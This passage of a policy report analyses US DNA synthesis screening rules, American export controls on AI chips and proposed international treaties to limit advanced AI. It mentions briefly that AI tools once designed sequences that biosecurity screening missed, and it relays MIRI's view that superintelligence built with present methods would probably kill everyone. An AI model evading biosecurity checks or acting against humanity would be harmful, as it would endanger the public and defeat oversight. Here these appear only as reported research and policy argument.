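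The White House published its DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, as a memorandum called NSTM-6. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it takes effect in phases and will apply in full from October 2027. From then on, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified companies, known as Adherent Suppliers.

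To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences that need attention and will test both the software and the suppliers with trial orders. The software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they cannot resolve. In the sum above, the tests should raise *d*, and the reports give the police a chance to act between attempts.

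The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. A certified machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. It can work offline only under conditions that NIST has checked. Few laboratories own them today, and IFP argues that building in controls now will be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later.

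A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from fraud. Universities therefore have good reason to police their own purchases.

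None of this applies to a company, a private laboratory or an individual who takes no federal research money. The text says agencies should encourage screening of all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism for achieving this. A certified supplier may screen its private customers too, but it doesn't have to. Suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to take part. A later president can also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding from Congress.

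Certification has another drawback if the list of certified suppliers is public. Grant holders need to know where they may buy, but anyone else could use the same list to identify suppliers that are not certified. IFP warned against publishing such lists for this reason. The problem would largely disappear if the law covered every supplier.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad and his colleagues at Sentinel Bio call NSTM-6 a big step but admit that screening may become less reliable than they had hoped. Scientists are getting better at assembling genes from short strands, and AI systems are becoming more capable in biology. The 50-nucleotide threshold partly addresses the first problem. On the second, IFP cites a study in *Science* which found that AI tools from about 2023 could design sequences that the screening software of the time missed. The software's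 developers have since updated it.

### Laws that would cover every supplier

Two bills in Congress would go further than NSTM-6. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced one of them, S. 3741, in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis suppliers to screen both orders and customers, regardless of who funds the research. It would also create a place at NIST to test new biosecurity tools and order a review of the government's existing powers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

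H.R. 10197, introduced in the House on 31 August, concerns the security of DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). It is apparently the bill ChinaTalk describes as narrower than the Senate's. NTI sees strengths in both and wants Congress to merge them. The merged law would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, including their sales to foreign customers, and would give the Commerce Department one year to write the rules.

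The bills have unusual support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that already pay for screening would gain from a law that made their competitors pay for it too. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI's own target is early in the next Congress.

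Other governments have taken different routes, which Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare.

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Whom it covers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Federally funded buyers and the suppliers they use | Issued; full force in October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Suppliers in general | Before Congress |
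| European Union | Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Suppliers and users, voluntarily | Published |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers | Stalled |
| China | No national screening rule | Some large suppliers screen voluntarily | No bill known |

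The European proposal is the most demanding. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue, whereas the main penalty under NSTM-6 is that buyers could lose their grants. Suppliers would also have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening.

New Zealand's bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. Britain's guidance has no penalties, though IFP says the government has since made mandatory screening a priority. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, estimated that each £1 spent on mandatory screening in Britain would save £3.50. Most of that benefit comes from preventing pandemics, whose probability nobody knows, so the ratio is much less certain than it looks.

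### Whether a large market can make foreign suppliers comply

The United States has no authority over a DNA supplier in Shenzhen or Nairobi, but it can keep that company from selling to American laboratories. Mehta and Hopkins expect this to spread screening around the world without a treaty. They put American buyers at 30–40% of world purchases of synthetic DNA, and reason that any company selling to those buyers would have to follow American rules wherever it is based. They estimate that American regulation could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders.

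Some evidence supports the mechanism. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers needed to qualify for American research grants. It did so under the weak 2024 framework, whereas the new policy is backed by tests and penalties. However, this is only one company, and Germany is a close trading partner whose suppliers sell widely in America.

Trial orders also let the United States check suppliers abroad. NIST can place an order with a foreign company and see what arrives, without having to enter its factory. A company that fails can lose its certification and its American grant-funded customers. The BWC has never had anything comparable. A foreign government may object, however, to American officials testing its companies in secret.

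A supplier will comply if its American business is worth more than the cost of screening. If it earns $1 million a year from customers with federal grants and screening costs $200,000, it will screen. A small company that sells only in its own region has no reason to spend the money, like the small traders whom secondary sanctions fail to deter. This is a serious problem for DNA because a malicious buyer would look for suppliers that have no financial reason to screen.

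The estimate of half the world's orders therefore overstates the gain in security. Like the 80% figure for capacity, it measures ordinary purchases, while the buyer in the calculation above needs only one willing supplier. It is also based on the rules covering the whole American market, but under NSTM-6 they cover only the federally funded part, so a foreign supplier could screen only those orders. Many companies would probably screen everything to avoid running two systems, but the policy does not require it.

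Leakage could make matters worse over time. Zakaria and colleagues point out that suppliers with little or no screening can charge less and deliver faster, and may attract customers whose orders other suppliers would question. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported that the suppliers they used did little or no screening. The main reasons were missing rules, cost and uncertainty about what to do, and few governments had refused to act. Zakaria and colleagues therefore recommend starting with free tools and simple checks, since small suppliers may give up if they are held to the most advanced standard from the start. Nearly all commercial screening services are American, which may put off some governments. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, keeps its free screening software in Switzerland partly to avoid appearing to serve any one country.

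The reach of DNA screening depends heavily on China. Suppose the United States and the EU required all their suppliers to screen orders, every supplier complied, and a quarter of suppliers everywhere else screened voluntarily. By IFP's count, about 52% of gene-length DNA suppliers would then screen orders, which would bring little benefit. If China adopted the same rule, the share would rise to about 77%. Assuming those suppliers caught 95% of dangerous orders, the chance of stopping all five of five dangerous orders placed with randomly chosen suppliers would rise from 3% to 21%.

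American purchasing power alone is unlikely to lead to a Chinese screening law. It influences China's large exporters, many of which already screen orders, but has less effect on companies that sell mainly at home. Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust between the two governments also makes it harder to share information about suspicious customers. A buyer whom an American supplier had refused could therefore still be unknown in China.

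ChinaTalk nevertheless argues that China might adopt screening for its own reasons. Its leaders do not want another pandemic to begin there, the government already runs extensive identity checks, and screening adds little to the time or cost of developing a drug. Unlike a ban on a weapon that a government wants for itself, a Chinese screening rule would protect China even if the United States did nothing, so neither country would need to trust the other first.

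## Export controls on AI chips

Only a handful of companies can make the chips that train and run the most capable AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has used this concentration to restrict China's access to advanced chips. It imposes the controls under its own export law, without a treaty or a supplier group, so they are a test of how far one country can limit AI in another that never agreed to the limits.

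### From design to finished chip

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled staff and chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms in minutes, and staff can change countries. Chips are the input most like enriched uranium, because they are physical objects that customs officers can count and stop, and because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town.

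A design company draws an AI chip's circuit. A factory called a foundry then prints it, layer by layer, onto a disc of silicon, using lithography machines that project the pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company makes lithography machines that use it. A packaging plant then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

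| Step | Main companies | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom | United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC, far ahead of Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
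| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

A chokepoint is a step that few suppliers perform and that is hard to replace. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

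The comparison with uranium has limits. A chip gives off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and most buyers want it for ordinary business. It can also be used from another country over the internet. Belfield's argument depends on the best models continuing to need more computing power. He accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it.

### A Taiwanese chip under American law

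The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. Suppose a British company designs a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H100, has TSMC make it in Taiwan and agrees to sell 1,000 of them to a cloud company in Shenzhen. No American company is a party to the sale, and the chips never enter the United States. The British company still needs an American licence, for three reasons:

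- **Production.** TSMC's plant relies on American machines and software, so the chip counts as a product of American technology.
- **Performance.** The rules multiply the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. The result is its total processing performance (TPP). An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800.
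- **Destination.** American rules require a licence for sales of such chips to China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule now applies worldwide. American law therefore covers the chips in any country, although shipments to many destinations still need no licence.

Under the rule, unlike under secondary sanctions, the United States claims authority over the chip itself. If the British company ships without a licence, the United States can put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and cut it off from American software and equipment. TSMC has even more to lose, since it could not run its plants for long without American machines and spare parts. When the United States applied a version of the rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

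### The four governments Washington needs

The United States dominates chip design but not the later steps of production, so its export controls depend on other countries. Without cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, Chinese foundries could buy most of the machines they need to make their own chips. Without Taiwan's cooperation, a Chinese designer could order chips from TSMC through a front company. South Korea matters because it makes high-bandwidth memory, and a processor without enough of that memory is much less useful for AI.

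American law formally applies to companies in all four countries, but their own governments control the ports, inspect the factories and prosecute violations. The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan tightened their licensing of other chipmaking equipment. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the two additional foreign direct product rules and the controls on high-bandwidth memory that the United States introduced in December 2024. The new rules exempted equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls, but not memory from South Korea.

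Cooperation costs these countries money. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. A bill before Congress, the Match Act, would have American officials negotiate with key allies for a period and then impose the controls on the allies' companies anyway. This could work quickly because ASML's machines contain American parts, but it would also give ASML a reason to replace them.

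### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces these controls. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarises its October 2022 rule, which covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and goods for making chips or supercomputers in China. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that were almost as powerful as the restricted ones but exchanged data with one another more slowly, which kept them under the rule's limit.

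The bureau closed that gap a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reports that the bureau changed the chip controls but kept the licence requirement for all of China. It also began to require licences for companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, so that a Chinese company could not avoid the requirement by taking delivery in Singapore. The bureau had to repeat this rule in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), apparently because some exporters had come to doubt that it still applied.

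In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. The order had apparently come from another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any link with Huawei. The following January the bureau published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless they can show otherwise or the designer has approval.

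The same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers: about 18 close partners could buy freely, countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and everyone else faced limits on how many chips they could import. Buyers could get more chips by accepting safety and security conditions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, 2025). Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025. Industry and many allies protested, and the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal came only in November 2026 and also ended a control on exporting the parameters of advanced models.

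In January 2026, by contrast, the bureau loosened its policy on direct sales to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. The best chip this allowed was Nvidia's H200, one generation behind its Blackwell chips. The text in the Federal Register limits sales of a product to China and Macau to half of its sales to customers in the United States, and requires the buyer to check its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. Few H200 sales to China seem likely for now. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October.

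Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. Three bills were due to become part of the annual defence bill, according to people Eastland does not name:

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class chips for China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; limits on remote access |
| Chip Security Act | A way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
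| Match Act | Wider limits on chipmaking equipment, including that of allied companies |

None of these measures had become law by 4 December 2026. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the measures' chances look good. On 3 December, an advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) put the chance of at least a couple of such measures passing as high as 65%.

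### Smuggled chips and the bureau that looks for them

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They worked largely from press investigations and other public evidence, and the range is wide because nobody counts smuggled chips.

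Court cases account for a small part of this smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the median estimate for 2024. Members of the network had relabelled the goods with the name of an invented company. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in 2025, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about the final user. The prosecutors used fraud law because breaking an American export rule is not in itself a crime there.

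The bureau has few people to find such cases. Its budget of about $190 million a year in 2024 and 2025 had to cover controls on all dual-use goods, and one officer posted abroad covered Southeast Asia. A smuggler can divert a server within days of delivery, but an inspector may arrive months later, if the host government allows the visit.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms, shows that staffing is not the only problem. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 because it suspected the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and it asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict the company,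 and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Such delays lower *r*, the chance of a response in the earlier inequality, even when officials already suspect a violation.

### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that can rent a chip in Malaysia does not need to smuggle one. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. Data centres in Southeast Asia built businesses renting computing power to Chinese customers. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity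 by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this route. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100 chips, at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the figure at about 750.

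Data centres that share work count as one. A Chinese company could therefore rent 500 chips in each of several unconnected buildings, but linking the buildings for one large training run would bring the total over the limit. The rule also covers customers from permitted countries who train models for a Chinese company. The only notable exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by shops and social networks.

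Chips already installed abroad can need a new licence if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. For example, if a Thai data centre bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers and now wants to rent 1,500 of them to a Chinese company, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer, even though the chips stay in the same racks. An operator that was already serving such customers above the limit has 90 days to obtain a licence.

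US Commerce Department rules require exporters to ask data centres how they check their customers and who owns those customers. If the operator will not answer, the rules presume that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rules also require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

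The legal basis for controlling remote access is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed legislation. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. A court might accept control over the chips but reject control over remote access. The bureau could then block new shipments but would have a weak claim over what operators do with the machines they already own.

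### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Squire Patton Boggs describes the December 2024 rules as meant both to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its domestic chip industry. These aims can conflict, because withholding foreign chips serves the first but also gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have to win from Nvidia.

The main output figure comes from Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former member of Congress who opposes tighter controls. It says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, but gives no source. The count also overstates Chinese capacity, because Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's. If each had a third of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, roughly the ratio for Huawei's main model of 2025, the 572,000 would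 equal about 190,000 Blackwells.

The columnist expects restrictions on chips to create a Chinese rival, and he cites satellites as a precedent. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, a measure he voted for. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American controls.

The satellite comparison is a fair warning, but several countries could already build satellites in 1998, whereas no company outside the Netherlands has sold an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. China was also funding a domestic chip industry years before the controls began, and its government has discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia products. Part of Huawei's growth would therefore have happened without the controls.

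Chinese AI companies' behaviour suggests that the controls hurt them. They rent chips abroad and pay smugglers' prices, which they probably wouldn't do if Huawei could supply everything they needed. In 2024 the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. But the same behaviour shows how much gets past the controls. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which cannot legally be exported to China. DePue made the claim on social media, and it needs confirmation.

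The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, and have probably also increased demand for Huawei's chips. Their effect on the progress of Chinese AI models is much harder to estimate, because developers who are short of chips also find ways to use fewer. The balance between these effects may change over time. A two-year delay matters a lot to someone who expects the decisive advances in AI within that time, and less to someone who expects them in fifteen years.

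### Controls built into the chip

An exporter usually cannot track a chip once it is in another country. Engineers have proposed building controls into the hardware so that the exporter keeps some influence over the chip after the sale.

**Location checks** use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100 × *t* km away. A chip that answers a Singapore server within 3 milliseconds is within 300 km. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. A thief can also disconnect the chip, in which case the exporter knows only that it has stopped replying.

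**Expiring licences** would go further by requiring each chip to receive a new coded permission every few months. Without one, the chip would slow down or stop. An exporting government could then shut off chips in a country that refuses all inspection, which customs officers cannot do.

**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees** would place a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how this processor could prove what the chip has done or restrict what it will do. It might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size, or block a model that had not passed required tests.

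| Control | What it could enforce in an outsider's territory | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Nothing directly; it reveals that a chip has moved or gone silent | Nvidia is introducing tracking software; the Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking |
| Expiring licence | A shutdown after the sale | Proposed |
| Flexible guarantee | Specific rules on training or use | Proposed |

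Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026 that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' locations for American audits. This weakens the industry's claim that tracking may be infeasible. But the requirement applies to customers who deal with Nvidia openly, and those who buy from smugglers are unlikely to install the software.

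Buyers object that a government can use anti-smuggling controls against them too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. The security objection is strongest against expiring licences, because anyone who stole the signing key or disrupted the permissions could stop data centres around the world.

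Aarne and Petrie take the fear of backdoors seriously and mention speculation that American intelligence weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed, so neither bloc could cheat alone. The blocs would still need a casing they both trusted, and inspectors would have to watch production.

Inspectors could also take finished devices apart. If they examine a random share *p* of all devices and somebody has tampered with *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If inspectors examined one device in every thousand, they would have about a 10% chance of finding a compromised device if there were 100 of them, a 63% chance if there were 1,000, and a 95% chance if there were 3,000. Sampling would therefore protect best against a large secret training run.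 Stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, which sampling would almost certainly miss.

These controls work only on chips that have them, and millions of chips already in use do not. A guarantee would cover China's own industry only if China built the same mechanism into Huawei's processors.

### Denying a good and imposing a duty

A state can withhold a good from another state without that state's cooperation. To keep Blackwell chips from China, the United States needed Nvidia, TSMC and a few other companies that depend on American customers or machines to comply. Duties such as checking customers, keeping records or testing a model before release are harder to enforce because someone in the other country has to keep performing them.

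Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre in Malaysia that wants American chips must show whom it serves. American officials cannot enter the building without Malaysia's consent, so they mostly see paperwork. Malaysia's own inspectors could look inside. The country's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

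This pressure lasts only while the operator wants more American chips. A company that runs on Huawei processors loses little by refusing to answer. The buyer must also be able to meet the condition. The January 2026 licences partly work this way, since a Chinese buyer can obtain an H200 by agreeing to check its remote users. But the ban on Blackwell chips depends on where a company is headquartered. A Chinese developer that tested every model before release would still not get a Blackwell chip, so the ban gives it no reason to test.

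## Proposed AI agreements and their rules for non-members

Several proposed agreements would let other countries buy advanced chips from members or sell AI products to them only if they accepted rules on AI. The American ban on chip sales to China offers no such way to qualify. None of the proposed agreements is in force, but researchers have worked out four designs in some detail.

| Design | Who must join first | What members owe | What outsiders lose | What happens to an outsider that goes ahead |
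|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified jurisdictions | States with large markets | National AI rules that meet an international standard | Sales of AI goods to members, and possibly chips | The trade ban continues |
| Chip agreement modelled on the NPT | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Certified AI rules and tracking of advanced chips | Large orders of the most advanced chips | Members withhold chips until it complies |
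| US–China coalition | The United States and China | Limits on training and research; inspection of chip clusters | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and, without special approval, other advanced chips | Sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, strikes |
| Middle-power coalition | States with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | Limits on AI development and joint penalties on violators | AI hardware and software, and sales of AI services to members | Penalties up to full economic isolation, with force in extreme cases |

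### Certifying countries before trading with them

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would check whether a country's AI rules met an agreed standard and whether the government enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. Civil aviation offered a precedent, since the United States limits flights by airlines from countries whose safety oversight does not meet international standards.

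The import ban would have been hard to apply because a customs officer can recognise a robot but cannot tell whether an uncertified AI model designed a shoe or wrote a washing machine's software. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol gave up a ban on goods made with CFCs for the same reason. Governments have since set up national institutes to test AI models and linked them in a network, but nobody certifies countries.

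Belfield proposed a narrower version in 2024, which would make certification a condition for chip exports. An international agency would set safeguards and check each country's rules, which could include risk assessments before large training runs, reports from data centres and independent tests before release. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members could not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country the agency had not found compliant. This copies the NPT's rule on supplying nuclear material.

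The five suppliers could start such a scheme without persuading anyone else. Belfield suggests that a register of chips could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. An outsider could not avoid the rule by stockpiling chips, because they become outdated within a few years. Belfield expects members to apply the rule because they would not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI companies by leaving them unregulated.

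The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule came closest to this idea, but it was one government's rule, and the next administration soon abandoned it. The chip agreement has no further penalty for an outsider that can make its own chips, so it would put much less pressure on China than on Saudi Arabia.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, wants to stop the most advanced AI development. Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence,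 potentially for decades.

The United States and China would lead the coalition because a smaller one would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped without making others stop, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would form an Executive Council in which each could block any decision. They could later admit other governments.

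The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Training | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Forbidden |

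These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but could not improve them much.

Members would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a declared facility open to inspectors. This threshold follows from the training limits. Running at half speed and low precision, 16 H100s do about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. They would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so a hidden cluster of this size could break the ban only slowly.

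This calculation holds only if training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years of such progress, the same 16 chips could do in 27 days the training that now takes two years. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips. That restriction would not bind non-members, and their discoveries could make small clusters dangerous everywhere.

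### What the draft denies to outsiders

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-member. They would also need approval to sell it other chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A non-member could still rent AI chips in member countries, where inspectors would see how it used them, but the coalition could withdraw this access too.

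Members also may not fund, host, teach, publish or equip prohibited research anywhere. For example, an American company could not avoid the treaty by paying an engineer in a non-member country to run experiments on chips in a third country. Members have weaker duties to act against outsiders. MIRI's *Summary* says they need not enforce the ban on non-signatories themselves, but must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others.

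If an outsider went ahead anyway, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy them with military force. A state that left the treaty would still be subject to these measures, and before leaving it would have to give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters.

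In a separate reply to the objection that non-members would race ahead, MIRI concedes that outsiders could hire away a few leading researchers, undercut member companies and secretly host work for member governments. It also concedes that monitoring outsiders would cost money, which would burden small members most, and that a pause without every country could not remove the danger completely.

But MIRI argues that the coalition could slow non-members enough to detect and stop them. If China, the United States and their close allies belonged, no non-member could make state-of-the-art AI chips, and the chips non-members already had would wear out. Members could also ban imports of AI services from non-members and share computing power with states that joined. Members would warn researchers that they could face arrest for prohibited work even if they moved to a non-member state.

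The argument about chips is the strongest part of this reply, but it depends on China joining. If China stayed out, its own chip industry could supply other outsiders. The argument also weakens over time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. MIRI thinks an outsider short of chips would need many years of research to get that far, and agrees that the treaty becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait.

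MIRI's historical examples, North Korea and Iran, are less reassuring. MIRI cites them as good examples of how the world can treat states that pursue forbidden technology. But sanctions did not stop North Korea, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and inspectors lost track of much of Iran's uranium after the attacks there. MIRI believes a single failure with superintelligence could kill everyone, whereas a nuclear treaty can survive one such failure.

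### A coalition without the superpowers

The middle-power proposal would start without the United States or China. It assumes that countries such as Germany, Japan and Brazil cannot win a race to superintelligence and that, without an agreement, they would have to ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respected their independence. These countries would adopt limits and inspections like those in MIRI's draft and press all other countries to accept them.

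The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. The European Union and Japan together have about a fifth of world GDP, but only about 7% of the population. The agreement would therefore probably need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Nigeria.

Members would agree in advance which AI activities were too dangerous and what the penalty for each would be. Penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would impose them at the same time, so that a superpower could not single out one for retaliation. In extreme cases, members would claim a right to use force in self-defence.

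The coalition would have real leverage if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined, because the chip industry depends on them. Its supporters hope the two superpowers would eventually compete to join, since each could then use the coalition's trade rules against the other. They accept that this has to happen early. A government that believes superintelligence is near, and expects it to bring lasting dominance, may tolerate even total isolation for a few years.

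### Whether enough states would join

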